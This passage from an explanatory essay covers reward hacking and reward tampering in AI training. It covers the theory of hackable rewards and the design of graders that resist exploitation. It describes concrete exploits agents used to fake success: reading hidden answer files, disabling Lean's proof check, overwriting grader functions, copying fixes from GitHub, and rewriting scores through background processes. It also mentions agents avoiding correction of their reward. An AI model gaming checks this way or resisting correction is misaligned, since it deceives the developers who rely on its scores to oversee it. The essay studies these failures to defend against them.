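Turner thinks aiming for anything like C is a mistake. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, he argues that "robust grading", which would hold up even if a smart agent directly optimised for a high score, is unnecessary and seems harder than the entire alignment problem. He is 95% confident that graders for real-world tasks will give some inputs high scores for irrelevant reasons, given that there are so many possible inputs and a superintelligent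 model to search them. But only a model that cares about the grader's output has a motive to search for these errors, and a model that cares about making diamonds would make diamonds instead. In Turner's view, reward is a tool for shaping the model, so it doesn't have to express exactly what the developers want.

This is a reasonable argument against making C the goal of training. B is still needed, because a model can earn reward from an exploit without having any goal concerning the grader. The evolved circuits earned reward this way.

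The objection about causal influence is weaker if training continues while people use the model. A reward that was hypothetical during the first run becomes real once the situation arises. In a comment on *Four usages of loss in AI*, another essay by Turner, a reader explains why it is still useful to ask whether bad behaviour would receive a high loss. (Loss is a number that training is designed to reduce, so a high loss has the same effect as a low reward.) If bad behaviour would receive a high loss, further training should eventually correct it. Developers then only have to worry about behaviour that is hard to change through training, or that causes a catastrophe before training can change it.

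So C matters in its own right for continued use. Further training would reinforce the farming if merges on the human farm still produced reward, and would discourage it if they didn't, though perhaps too late to help the people on the farm.

### Ngo's question about causes

The researcher Richard Ngo avoids Shah's counterfactual by asking what caused the misbehaviour. If the model isn't learning in the new situation, the score the old reward function would give there doesn't affect its behaviour. The behaviour depends on the rewards the model received in training and on its inductive biases, its tendencies to learn one pattern rather than another from the same data. Ngo suggests measuring how much the developers would have had to change the training rewards to prevent the misbehaviour. If correcting a few of them would have been enough, the rewards were mainly responsible.

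By this test, rewards were mainly responsible for the hacking in the LeetCode experiment. When the researchers removed successful hacks from the updates, the hacking rate reached only 0.9% instead of 79%. Shah's scenarios have no mistaken rewards to correct, so generalisation seems to be responsible. But this depends on what developers can reward. Ngo points out that if they learn to base rewards on a model's internal activity, more failures will count as failures of reward. The second scenario would then be one of them, because the developers could have penalised the deceptive reasoning.

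Ngo's question also involves a counterfactual about how the model would have turned out with different rewards. Developers can sometimes answer it by retraining the model, but they can't retrain a model to find out what a merge on a human farm "would have" earned.

The weakness of this approach is that a failure may have several causes. *My preferred framings for reward misspecification and goal misgeneralisation*, an essay building on Ngo and Shah's ideas, discusses a game of hide-and-seek in which the hiders used a glitch to throw away a ramp that the seekers needed. The essay argues that the game's faulty physics was as much to blame as the reward function, though people usually blame the reward function. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) likewise calls the boundary between flawed rewards and poorly constrained environments "fuzzy", because the two together define the task. In the sorting example,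 the developers could fix the problem either by moving the answer file or by giving 0 to any submission that opened it.

Ngo puts reward tampering in a separate category. If an agent learns to hack the hardware that computes its reward, he doesn't think either a bad reward function or bad generalisation is the right description. *On the confusion between inner and outer misalignment* proposes that developers state which responsibilities belong to the reward function and which to the training process. This would help them agree on what to fix, though different teams could divide the responsibilities differently.

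### Choosing a definition for a purpose

Shah recommends that developers first decide what counts as good feedback and then build a process that provides it, instead of sorting every failure into one of two types. The right choice depends on what the developers need to know.

An engineer who changes the code that compares two lists needs A and can check it before any model runs. A team deciding whether to keep a finished model needs B, because only the scores the model received could have shaped it. If the team finds that the model copied its answers in 200 attempts, it can remove those attempts and train again, as in Ngo's test.

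C suits decisions about future attempts. A company that wants to reuse its grader with a more capable model can't rely on the old training record, since the new model may find routes that the old one never tried. The same applies if the company gives the grader to other developers or leaves it running while customers use the model. The company may not be able to establish C completely, but it can still use it to decide which files and permissions to examine.

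D matters when developers want to infer from a good training record that they can trust the model where they can't check its work. They can't meet it by improving a grader that sees only behaviour. If two models write the same useful pull request by the same steps, one to help the programmers and the other to deceive them, any such grader has to give both the same score. Another comment on *Four usages of loss in AI* argues similarly that if a reward already tracks good behaviour exactly, replacing it with a different reward based on behaviour would only make things worse, because the new one would sometimes reward the wrong actions as well.

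## What theory says about whether a correct reward is possible

Definition C requires the reward to give the deserved score on every trajectory the model could produce. Developers might accept a reward that is wrong on some trajectories, as long as a model that earns more of it never behaves worse. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) works out when such a reward exists.

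### When more reward can mean worse behaviour

Write $J^*(\pi)$ for the intended return of a policy $\pi$, which is the total reward it would collect on average if every reward were the intended one. Write $\hat J(\pi)$ for its delivered return. Skalse and colleagues call the two rewards hackable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, with

$$\hat J(\pi') > \hat J(\pi) \quad\text{and}\quad J^*(\pi') < J^*(\pi).$$

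Otherwise the rewards are unhackable. A pair of rewards can count as hackable even if training never moves from $\pi$ to $\pi'$. Skalse and colleagues chose this strict definition because nobody understands well enough which policies training will pass through.

Suppose a model has three policies for the sorting task:

| Policy | Intended return | Delivered return |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.7 | 0.7 |
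| Idle | 0 | 0 |
| Exploit | 0 | 1 |

Switching from the honest policy to the exploit raises the delivered return from 0.7 to 1 and lowers the intended return from 0.7 to 0, so the rewards are hackable. Now suppose the exploit reads the answer file, and the developers move that file to a machine the model can't reach. Only the honest and idle policies remain, and the two rewards agree on both, so they are now unhackable, even though the formula and the code that compares the lists haven't changed. Whether a reward is correct in this sense therefore depends on what the model can reach, and the rewards become hackable again if a later model finds a way into the other machine.

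Whether a reward is hackable also depends on details that are easy to get wrong. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean any selection of three rooms. Suppose the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the owner, and the robot earns 1 for each room it cleans. A selection that earns the robot more is never worth less to the owner, so this reward is unhackable. If the third room is worth 3, the same reward is hackable. The robot earns 2 for cleaning the first two rooms and only 1 for the third, but the first two are worth 2.5 to the owner and the third is worth 3.

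### Why almost correct is not enough

A reward is trivial on a set of policies if every policy in the set gets the same return. Two rewards are equivalent on the set if they rank its policies the same way, including ties. An open set is a region of policies in which every action probability can change slightly in any direction. Skalse and colleagues' main theorem is that if a set of policies contains an open set, any two rewards that are unhackable and non-trivial on it are also equivalent on it. The set of all stochastic policies, which may choose their actions at random, contains an open set.

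The paper's abstract simplifies this by leaving out equivalent rewards. It states that two rewards can be unhackable on this set only if one of them is constant. But if developers double every intended reward, the new reward isn't constant, and still no change of policy can raise one return and lower the other.

Rewards that are unhackable among a few fixed policies can become hackable once a model can choose randomly between those policies. Suppose the exploit in the table had a delivered return of 0.5 instead of 1. The rewards would be unhackable among the three listed policies, because the honest policy would have the highest return on both rewards and the other two would tie on the intended one. But a model can also be honest half the time and idle the other half, which gives it a return of 0.35 on both. Switching from that policy to the exploit raises the delivered return to 0.5 and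 lowers the intended return to 0.

The proof relies on a geometric fact. For each policy, list how often it takes each action in each state, counting later visits for less if the task discounts future reward. The return is a weighted sum of the numbers in this list, with the rewards as weights. Each reward therefore defines a direction in the space of lists along which its return rises fastest. Let $u$ be this direction for the intended reward and $v$ for the delivered reward, both of length 1. In an open set, the policy can move a little in any direction the environment allows, including $v - u$. The delivered and intended returns then change in proportion to

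$$v\cdot(v-u) = 1 - u\cdot v, \qquad u\cdot(v-u) = u\cdot v - 1.$$

If $u$ and $v$ differ, $u \cdot v$ is less than 1, so the first change is positive and the second is negative. If they are the same, the returns differ only by a positive factor and a constant, so the rewards are equivalent.

The theorem rules out a useful reward that ranks some policies differently from the intended one and is still safe to increase without limit. It doesn't rule out definition C, because a reward that satisfies C gives the same returns as the intended one and can't be hacked.

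The theorem still applies if developers consider only policies that score close to the maximum, or only policies that are nearly deterministic, because both sets contain open regions. For finite sets of policies, Skalse and colleagues found that some non-trivial, non-equivalent, unhackable reward always exists. But developers would still have to find such a reward, and the one they have may not qualify.

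*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the finite result, which doesn't hold if the lists of visits for all the policies lie on a single line, as they must when there are only two policies. With just the honest and idle policies, any non-trivial reward either ranks honest above idle, which makes it equivalent to the intended reward, or ranks idle above honest, which makes it hackable.

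It is less clear what the theorem implies for a language model, because it requires an open set of policies and the policies a network can represent don't contain one. Giving every token some probability, as a language model does, isn't enough. An open set needs a separately adjustable probability for every possible token after every possible text, and even billions of parameters are too few for that. The theorem therefore doesn't apply directly. Skalse and colleagues give examples of infinite policy sets without open regions, some of which allow unhackable rewards while others don't. The three-policy example shows that a reward can be hackable even when a model has much less freedom than an open set requires.

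Under the definition, rewards also count as hackable no matter how little harm the hack does. If a safeguard limited the earlier exploit, which earns 1, to at most one attempt in 1,000, the rewards would still be hackable. But a model that maximised delivered reward would be honest in the other 999 attempts, so its intended return would be 0.6993 instead of 0.7. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict, and suggest that later work ignore small losses or weight each hack by how likely training is to find it.

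### Two results from 2026

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the theory to agents that plan with a world model, an internal model that predicts the effects of their actions. A world model is exploitable if it predicts that one policy will do better than another when the reverse is true. The paper proves that exploitability is essentially unavoidable on large sets of policies, and recovers the theorem of Skalse and colleagues as a special case. So a planner whose predictions were slightly wrong could choose the worse policy even with a reward that satisfied definition C.

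World models are harder to make safe than rewards in one respect, because the conditions that guarantee an unhackable reward on a finite set don't guarantee an unexploitable world model. But the paper relaxes its definition to allow a tolerance and derives a planning horizon over which an agent is guaranteed to stay within that tolerance. Skalse and colleagues had left this kind of approximate guarantee for rewards to future work.

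*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) makes the stronger claim that hacking is inevitable whenever developers optimise an agent against an evaluation with fewer dimensions than their true objective. The argument comes from economics, where Holmström and Milgrom showed in 1991 that workers with several tasks move their effort towards the ones an employer can measure. This is a good description of a model that neglects whatever its tests don't cover. But "inevitable" is too strong without an assumption about what the agent can do. A model that can only do the task honestly or do nothing can't shift effort from the unmeasured parts of the task to the measured part, even if its score is a single number.

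### How a slight error can cause a complete failure

The exploit in the safeguard example cost only a thousandth of the intended return. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, constructed a case in which a small error in the reward leads to the worst possible behaviour. The error is to confuse the reward of a state with its value, meaning the reward that someone can expect to collect from that state onwards. People often do this when they give a learner credit for progress. Marklund and colleagues write the mistaken reward, up to a change of scale and a constant, as

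$$\hat r = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*,$$

where $r$ is the true reward, $V_*$ is the value under the best policy and $\beta$ is the degree of confusion.

Their environment has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state with no reward. When it tries to leave, it succeeds with a small probability $\epsilon$ at each step and reaches an intermediate state that costs 1. From there it can move on to the goal, which pays a large reward $M$ and returns it to the common state, or it can stay where it is. Take $M = 100$, $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.05$, and measure values from the common state:

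| State | True reward | Value | Mistaken reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Intermediate | −1 | 97.1 | 3.9 |
| Goal | 100 | 99.0 | 99.95 |

The mistaken reward is almost exactly right at the goal. But an agent that keeps travelling to the goal earns only about 1.02 of the mistaken reward per step, because it spends so long in the common state, while an agent that stays in the intermediate state earns 3.9. Under the true reward, the first agent earns 0.97 per step and the second earns −1, the lowest average any policy can get. In this example, a $\beta$ of just over 2% is enough for staying to earn more of the mistaken reward than travelling. Marklund and colleagues proved that the same thing happens for any fixed degree of confusion, however slight, once $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough.

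The confusion can arise without carelessness. Marklund and colleagues considered a reward learned from people's choices between single steps, where the people take the future into account but the learning method assumes they don't. With unlimited data, the method learns the value function, up to a constant, so $\beta$ is 1. In an earlier experiment with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent with a learned reward climbed to the top rung of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there instead of finishing the level, which would have ended its rewards.

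The theorem covers only the three-state environment. Marklund and colleagues expect trouble wherever the best states are hard to revisit and some valuable but unrewarded state is easy to stay in, but they haven't proved this in general. They also expect real learned rewards to depart from their formula. Still, the example shows that under definition C, a reward that is close to correct in every state need not produce behaviour that is close to correct. Developers who add credit for progress by hand have a partial remedy in a 1999 method by Ng, Harada and Russell, which constructs such credit without changing which policies are better.

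### When the reward function is part of the environment

In the three-state example, the agent can't change the numbers in the table. Everitt and colleagues made the reward function part of the environment to model agents that can. At time $t$ the delivered reward is $R(S_t;\Theta_t)$, where $S_t$ is the state of the rest of the world and $\Theta_t$ is the reward parameters, the settings that determine what earns reward. The intended reward is $R(S_t;\Theta_*)$, with fixed parameters $\Theta_*$. The agent can therefore raise the delivered reward by changing either the rest of the world or the parameters.

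Their running example is a grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The delivered reward is

$$R_t = \Theta^{\text{diamond}}_t \times (\text{diamonds in goal}) + \Theta^{\text{rock}}_t \times (\text{rocks in goal}).$$

The user wants diamonds and no rocks, so the intended parameters are +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The program starts with a mistaken setting that rewards rocks instead. If the agent passes the user's square, the user corrects the setting. But each parameter also has its own square, and the agent can switch the parameter between −1 and +1 by stepping on that square.

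An agent that maximises delivered reward switches both parameters to +1 and collects everything. With one diamond and two rocks in the goal area, it receives 3 at each step, but the intended reward is $1 - 2 = -1$. If an agent brought in only the diamond under the intended setting, both rewards would be 1.

The main remedy that Everitt and colleagues examine goes back to a 2007 proposal by Jürgen Schmidhuber. When the agent compares plans at time $k$, it imagines where each plan would lead and scores the results with its present parameters:

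$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_k) \quad\text{instead of}\quad \sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_t).$$

A plan to switch a parameter later no longer looks attractive, because the switch doesn't change $\Theta_k$.

However, the present parameters may be wrong, as they are at the start in the grid. An agent that expects its future self to follow whatever parameters it has by then has reason to keep the present ones, so it avoids the user, who would correct them, and gathers rocks. Another agent plans as though its present parameters will govern all its later actions, even though they may not. It has no reason to avoid the user, so it receives the correction and gathers diamonds.

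Developers have to choose between an agent that protects its reward function from accidents and one that lets people change it. The second kind can undo its own work, for example by pushing rocks into the goal area and then clearing them out after people correct its reward function.

The results also rest on assumptions that could fail in practice. Both versions need the reward parameters to be private, so that they affect the world only through the agent's actions. Otherwise an agent might change them to persuade others that it will cooperate. The rewards must also depend on the state of the world and not on the parameters in force at the time. The first version also requires that the parameters carry no information about how the world works. Otherwise the agent might alter them to learn from the user's reaction.

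Even if the assumptions hold, the remedy removes only the incentive to tamper. An agent could still step on a parameter square by accident. The remedy is also designed for an agent that scores imagined plans, whereas policy-gradient training would reinforce any parameter change that happened to raise the score. Everitt and colleagues modelled agents that learn while they act, and left training in separate phases to later work.

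They also proved a positive result that bears on definition C. An agent may leave the reward function alone but give it false observations, for instance by taping pictures of diamonds to its own camera. If some deterministic policy reliably does the task, then there is a reward function that avoids this problem. It uses the full history of actions and observations, and rewards the agent only while the agent has followed that policy. On one version of the grid, it would reward an agent for stepping up, stepping right and stopping.

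Nobody would use such a reward, because programming the policy directly would be easier. It also fails if the agent can replace the reward function, since the old function can't penalise anything afterwards. But it shows that an agent's control over the grader's input doesn't by itself make a correct reward impossible.

### When the learner can't tell which rewards are wrong

The model of corrupted rewards that Everitt and colleagues published in 2017 shows why a learner can't tell from the rewards alone which ones to distrust. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) points out that the model can represent faulty sensors, rewards learned from imperfect human demonstrations, and agents that seize control of their own reward or avoid supervision.

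Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the learner knows nothing about how they are corrupted. For every world with intended reward $r(s)$ in state $s$, there is another possible world in which the intended reward is $1 - r(s)$ and a different corruption produces the same observations. The learner can't distinguish the two worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. If it collects 80 units of intended reward in 100 steps in one world, it collects 20 in the other.

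Everitt and colleagues turned this into a "no free lunch" theorem about regret, which is how far a learner falls short of one that knew the true rewards. Whatever strategy the learner uses, its worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible strategy. Without further information, the robot that gets the maximum reading in the shower has no more reason to suspect that reading than the one it gets for baking cakes.

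The theorem makes the very pessimistic assumption that any kind of corruption is possible. Everitt and colleagues therefore tried a much easier setting, in which the learner can go anywhere, most states are good and only a few are corrupt. They constructed cases where two corrupt states cause almost complete failure. With 100 states that might be corrupt, the learner's regret approaches 0.99 per step, out of a possible 1. This happens even to a learner that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the intended one, because the state that looks best may be the worst.

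These results limit what a learner can infer but not what developers can build, so they don't rule out definition C. The limit on inference also applies to developers who have only a log of scores, because a log of corrupted rewards can be identical to a log of correct ones.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent can learn the reward of the shower only by standing in the shower, where its sensor is broken. Everitt and colleagues showed that decoupled feedback, which lets an agent in one state learn about the reward of another, can avoid this problem. Suppose the agent's observations are corrupt in at most $q$ states. The agent can learn all the true rewards if it can observe each one from a state known to be safe, or from more than $2q$ states. With $q = 1$, observations from three states are enough, because at most one is wrong and the other two agree. Someone still has to know $q$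 or guarantee that a state is safe, and neither can be learned from the rewards.

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) applies a similar idea to actions. The agent's policy produces two actions independently. The agent carries out one and asks a supervisor to approve or disapprove of the other. Training then uses the supervisor's answer to adjust the probability of the action the supervisor judged.

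To see why this helps, suppose the supervisor gives an honest action 1 and a tampering action 0, but carrying out the tampering action adds 10 to whatever feedback comes back. If the agent asks about the action it carries out, tampering gets 10 and honesty gets 1. If it asks about a separate action and tampers half the time, both answers rise by 5 on average. Honesty gets 6 and tampering gets 5, so the update still favours honesty. More generally, let $a$ be the action carried out, $q$ the action asked about, $D(q)$ the supervisor's true opinion and $c(a)$ the amount that tampering adds. The average update is proportional to

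$$\mathbb E\big[(D(q)+c(a))\,\nabla\log\pi(q)\big] = \mathbb E\big[D(q)\,\nabla\log\pi(q)\big] + \mathbb E[c(a)]\;\mathbb E\big[\nabla\log\pi(q)\big].$$

The last factor is zero because the probabilities of all the actions always add up to 1, so the tampering doesn't change the average update.

This works only if tampering changes the feedback by the same amount whichever action the agent asked about. An agent could defeat it by installing code that specifically approves of tampering. The supervisor must also judge an action without seeing its results, and must account for its later consequences, because the agent treats approval as a complete verdict on the action. The paper's experiments avoided this difficulty by using a trained network in place of the supervisor. The method would be hard to use with the sorting grader, which has to run a submission to score it, because a submission can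 read files when it runs.

### Whether the grader could ever know enough

Even if no model can read or alter the grader, the developers still have to specify how it should score attempts. If there are $n$ possible attempts and each deserves a 0 or a 1, there are $2^n$ ways to score them. If the developers' wishes followed no pattern, they would need to answer $n$ yes-or-no questions to specify the right scoring. An agent that makes only 20 two-way choices has 1,048,576 possible attempts, and real agents make many more choices.

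The developers' wishes follow patterns, so a single rule, such as one against reading the answer file, settles a huge number of cases. But rules have exceptions, and the developers may not know what they think about an unusual attempt until they see it. A learned grader handles the cases that the rules don't settle by generalising from cases that people have judged, so it is least reliable on attempts unlike any of those. Even if the developers had a perfect judge, they might lack the resources to consult it about every attempt.

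Longer training makes this worse. Each attempt gives the model more information about what the grader rewards, but the grader learns more about what the developers want only when someone provides that information. Developers can train a grader to search for weaknesses in the model's work, but searching better doesn't settle whether a borderline attempt should count.

The developers could instead assign probabilities to several possible reward functions, and the model would avoid actions that look slightly better under one and disastrous under others. This is more cautious than treating a single guess as certain. But the developers would still have to decide which functions to include, how likely each one is and what counts as evidence, and those decisions require some of the information they are missing.

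This argument comes closest of those here to ruling out definition C for open-ended tasks, although it is not a theorem. It is much weaker for narrow tasks. For example, "return the same numbers in increasing order" completely describes sorting, and the difficulty there comes from the machine that runs the grader.

The limit may also be far from present practice. In one of the training tasks that OpenAI reviewed after the Hugging Face incident, an agent earned reward after it made itself an administrator and changed the machine's clock. Almost any reviewer, human or model, could have seen that this was wrong without more information about human wishes, but the reward didn't take such a judgement into account.

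### If training stops short of the maximum

Hackability describes what could happen if the policy changed, and Marklund's theorem describes policies that maximise the mistaken reward. Neither gives the probability that a particular training run will go wrong. Skalse and colleagues state that a hackable reward doesn't guarantee hacking, and list limiting optimisation as one way to prevent it.

In their 2017 paper, Everitt and colleagues analysed one such limit, called quantilisation, which means choosing at random among the options that score well instead of taking the one that scores best. Suppose 1,000 states have high observed rewards and at most 10 of them are corrupt. An agent that picks one of the 1,000 at random and stays there has at most a 1% chance of picking a corrupt state. An agent that picks the state with the highest observed reward may pick a corrupt one every time.

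This protection depends on exploits being rare among the high-scoring options, and training can make them common. In the earlier calculation, an exploit that always succeeded grew from 3.2% of attempts after five updates to 97% after fifteen. Choosing randomly among the successful attempts would have been fairly safe after five updates but almost useless after fifteen, even though the grader and the available policies stayed the same.

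## How graders are made harder to exploit

Choosing at random among high-scoring attempts gives little protection once exploits are common, so developers mostly try to remove the exploits. They can patch each flaw as it turns up, but the next grader may have the same flaw in a different form. In September 2026 Zheng and colleagues published a more general approach, BenchShield, which models the whole path from task to score and checks whether an attempt followed it. They designed it for evaluating AI agents, but a training grader produces scores along the same path.

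### Seven conditions on the path from task to score

BenchShield divides every attempt into the same sequence of stages. The system sets up the task, the agent works on it and submits its output, the grader computes a result, and the system records the reward and releases any logs or feedback. Zheng and colleagues identified where in this sequence each exploit reported by other researchers occurred. From this they derived seven conditions, and the table shows how they apply to the sorting grader.

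| Condition | What it requires | How the sorting grader could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | The agent can't see what the grader keeps secret | A submission opens the answer file |
| Authority | The agent can't change anything that belongs to the grader | A submission replaces the comparison function |
| Handoff | Only the outputs that the developers listed reach the grader | The grader also loads a settings file that the submission left behind |
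| Reward provenance | The recorded score comes from the grader's own output | The training system reads the score from a file that the submission can overwrite |
| Failure handling | A crash, a timeout or a malformed output never counts as a pass | The grader treats a missing answer file as a match |
| Release and reset | Feedback reveals no secrets, and nothing carries over from earlier attempts | The last attempt's answer file is still there, and the lists haven't changed |
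| Semantic adequacy | An accepted result means what the developers intended | The submission sorts only lists of the length that the grader draws |

Before an attempt, BenchShield reads the task's files and settings and labels everything that is secret or that the agent controls. It then follows the labels through every operation that could pass them on, looking for routes that break a condition. This is a practical method related to noninterference, but it traces where a secret could go instead of comparing runs with different secrets. During the attempt, BenchShield records events such as file writes and checks whether the agent used one of the routes it found.

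The formal part of BenchShield covers the first six conditions. Zheng and colleagues wrote them in TLA+, a language for describing a system as states and the steps between them, and ran a checker that explores every state a finite model can reach. They checked that a protected system never breaks a condition and that switching off a protection produces an example of a violation. They also checked that an honest attempt can still succeed, which rules out a design that satisfies every condition by failing every attempt.

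The model contains no real files, permissions or processes, so these results are about the design. Anyone who applies them to a real run has to trust BenchShield's own components, and has to trust the host machine, operating system and container software (which runs programs in isolated environments) to enforce the controls they report.

The seventh condition doesn't fit into the model, because no rule about files and permissions can determine whether a passing answer is what the developers wanted. BenchShield gives each question like this to a language model, along with only the evidence for that question. The language models can flag an attempt but can't alter the recorded events.

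In a test of 144 runs, BenchShield never certified a deliberate exploit as clean. But it wrongly flagged 3 of the 50 honest runs on exploitable tasks, and it gave no verdict on 18 runs.

### Two exploits that an isolated grader accepted

Zheng and colleagues motivate the design with two runs on Terminal-Bench 3, a benchmark of command-line tasks. In both, the grader ran in its own environment, where the agent couldn't change it.

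One task was to prove a theorem in Lean, a programming language in which a small program called the kernel checks every proof. The agent edited the proof's source file to turn on a debugging option that skips this check, and supplied an expression that didn't prove the theorem. The grader applied the agent's changes and rebuilt the project from scratch, as designed. The build succeeded, so the agent scored 1.

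The agent was allowed to submit that file, but a setting inside it changed what a successful build meant. The developers could reject submissions that include the debugging option, but this would stop only one version of the exploit. A more general fix would keep the checker's settings out of anything the agent can submit.

In the other run, on the telecom task, the agent copied its groupings from published labels. The result passed all ten tests because nothing in the submitted file showed where the groupings had come from. Blocking the agent's internet access would have prevented this exploit, but not the one in Lean.

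### What 456 attempts can show

Zheng and colleagues also collected 456 attempts from more than 31,000 public runs on three benchmarks and had three people review each one. They found reward hacking in 314 (69%). This figure isn't an estimate of how often agents cheat, although they cite it as confirmation of the scale of the problem.

The collection contains only attempts with complete records and includes exploits that someone deliberately elicited. The paper describes no random sampling. Two of the benchmarks had 31,482 runs, but only 73 of the collection's 456 attempts came from them. The other 383 came from checks by the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 3. If every run outside the collection was honest, the overall exploit rate would be about 1%.

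In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) told three leading models to cheat on 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks, without showing them the graders' code, and found exploits in 409 tasks (22%). This measures how many tasks a model can exploit when asked to, not how often it would do so unprompted.

The 456 attempts are more useful as evidence of how exploits develop. The median exploit began 60% of the way through an attempt and first succeeded at 76%, usually after some legitimate work. Many exploits combined several weaknesses. In the most common combination (24 cases), the agent gained control of something that belonged to the grader and used it to supply the reward. In another 21 cases, the agent used that control to cause a failure that the grader counted as a pass. Stricter failure handling could have stopped these 21 even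 after the agent had gained control.

### Six ways to isolate a grader

For each condition, Zheng and colleagues counted the tasks on which an agent had broken it and worked out how many of those tasks each isolation measure would have fixed on its own.

| Measure | Share of the affected tasks it would fix |
|---|---|
| Run the grader in a separate environment | 82–95% for observation, authority, handoff and reward provenance |
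| Hide the grader's files until grading starts | Most of the effect of a separate environment on observation |
| Run the agent as a user without special privileges | About half for observation and for authority |
| Make the task's files read-only | A third for authority |
| Restrict the agent's requests to the operating system | 2% |
| Block network access | 2% |

None of the six helps with failure handling or semantic adequacy, because both depend on how the grader interprets what it receives, while isolation controls access to the grader.

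The percentages come from tracing exploits that had already happened, so they don't account for what an agent would try next. The figure for network access is probably too low, because most agents in the collection had easier routes on the machine itself.

Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) closed those routes during a real training run, which they describe in *Avalon-M1*. Their company, General Reasoning, used 147 environments to train a model whose copies work together as an organisation. One environment, OpenSWE, asked for fixes to existing software, and agents could find the real fix in the stored history of changes. After the developers removed it, 24 of the 66 sessions in one audit fetched the code or the fix from GitHub instead. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, and the rest scored 0.05.

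### Attacking and repairing graders automatically

Zeng and colleagues built a system that automatically isolates graders and searches for exploits that isolation misses. It first runs a known correct solution in a disposable environment and records which files the solution changes. Those files become the list of permitted outputs. The system then puts the grader in a separate sandbox and copies only the listed files into it. The first list is deliberately broad and often includes the agent's whole working directory.

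A language model then attacks the grader. It can read the grader's code and has three tries per round to earn full reward without doing the task. If it succeeds, another model analyzes the attack and proposes a change to the grader, the agent's environment or the list of permitted outputs. A reviewer rejects any change that weakens the tests or alters the task. The system also replays its stored honest solutions and has a fresh solver, given no information about the change, do the task normally. If the change passes these checks, the system accepts it and attacks the new version, for up to 15 rounds.

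One task, a fix to the astronomy library Astropy, shows why a single repair may not be enough. After separation, an agent could still replace the real tests with its own, so the system cut the list of files to one and gave the grader its own tests. The attacker then disabled a comparison function that the tests imported from another library. The repairing model wrote a new comparison function, but the attacker overwrote it, so the next repair put the comparison directly into the tests. The attacker later invented answers for the test cases, skipped tests and made the grader exit early.

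GPT-5.6-Luna, a relatively weak model, both attacked and repaired the graders. Zeng and colleagues then tested the repaired graders against stronger models. The table shows the share of attempts by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 that succeeded on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks.

| | Original grader | After separation | After repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempts | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |
| Attacks without help | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
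| Attacks with descriptions of known exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Attacks with the grader's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |

Separation defeats most of the known exploits, which usually replace a program that the grader is about to run. It does very little against an attacker that has read the grader's code. The repairs help more, but attackers with the code still succeeded in at least one of three attempts on 71.6% of the tasks.

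The checks on each repair matter because a grader that rejects everything is impossible to exploit. Without them, attacks with the grader's code succeeded slightly less often (57.5%), but the success rate of honest attempts fell to 71.2%. On a task to build an image classifier, one proposed repair accepted all 11 stored solutions. The fresh solver then wrote a valid program that needed a file missing from the list of permitted outputs, so the system rejected the repair, and the next version added the file to the list.

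The process cost about $1.45 per Terminal-Bench task in model fees, so developers could afford to repeat it as their models improve. But Zeng and colleagues didn't test whether training with repaired graders produces less exploitation. A lower attack rate may not be enough. In the earlier idealised calculation, each update roughly doubled an exploit's odds, so making the exploit ten times rarer would delay its spread by only about three updates. Whether a repair removes every exploit from a task matters more. Across all three benchmarks, Opus 5 had exploited 295 tasks without help. After the repairs, 201 of them (68%) withstood three new attempts each, though a training run might include thousands.

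### What developers found in their own environments

Zarov and colleagues audited their environments every one to three days during training and made 305 fixes in 114 code repositories. Many of these fixes dealt with crashes and broken tasks rather than exploits. The most common exploitable flaw, found in 60 environments, was that the environment gave away part of the answer, often through feedback or error messages. For example, SWE-rebench V2, a set of software repair tasks, listed every hidden test by name after each failed submission.

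In 16 environments, an agent could earn much of the score by always giving the same answer. One task was to write an interpreter for WebAssembly, a format for programs that run in web browsers. An interpreter that printed "error" for every program earned 75% of the best honest score, and 53 of 225 sessions finished with exactly that score. Zarov and colleagues now adjust such graders so that constant or empty answers earn about zero.

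Some agents also defeated existing defences. One task was to write a compiler for the programming language C, and the environment included the public test programs and a working C compiler. An agent ran the working compiler on the test programs and stored the outputs in a table. The developers had expected this, so their grader renamed variables and changed the spacing before testing. But the agent's table ignored names and spacing, so it matched all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, while the best honest compiler scored 289. When the developers also changed the programs' structure, the table failed on 98.6% of them. The developers think the only complete fix is to use new programs for each attempt.

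In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) looked for exploits by attacking their own graders while developing a benchmark of 69 long programming projects. Each grader runs in a separate container. In one early version, a background process waited for the grader to finish and changed the score to 1. In another, a cryptographic function stored its earlier outputs and seemed to run 194 times faster than the original, compared with 38 times for the developers' own solution. The grader now changes the input on every timed call. Isolation doesn't fix how a grader handles failures, so the graders also give zero if the build fails or if fewer tests run than expected.

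*IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes how IQuest Research guarded against cheating while training an open model. The developers remove existing solutions from the environment before each attempt, block commands that would retrieve them during it, and inspect the finished attempt for cheating. They leave confirmed cases out of training. In the LeetCode experiment, hacking still rose slowly after similar filtering, which suggests that filtering helps a great deal but doesn't prevent hacking completely.

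### When the defences block honest work

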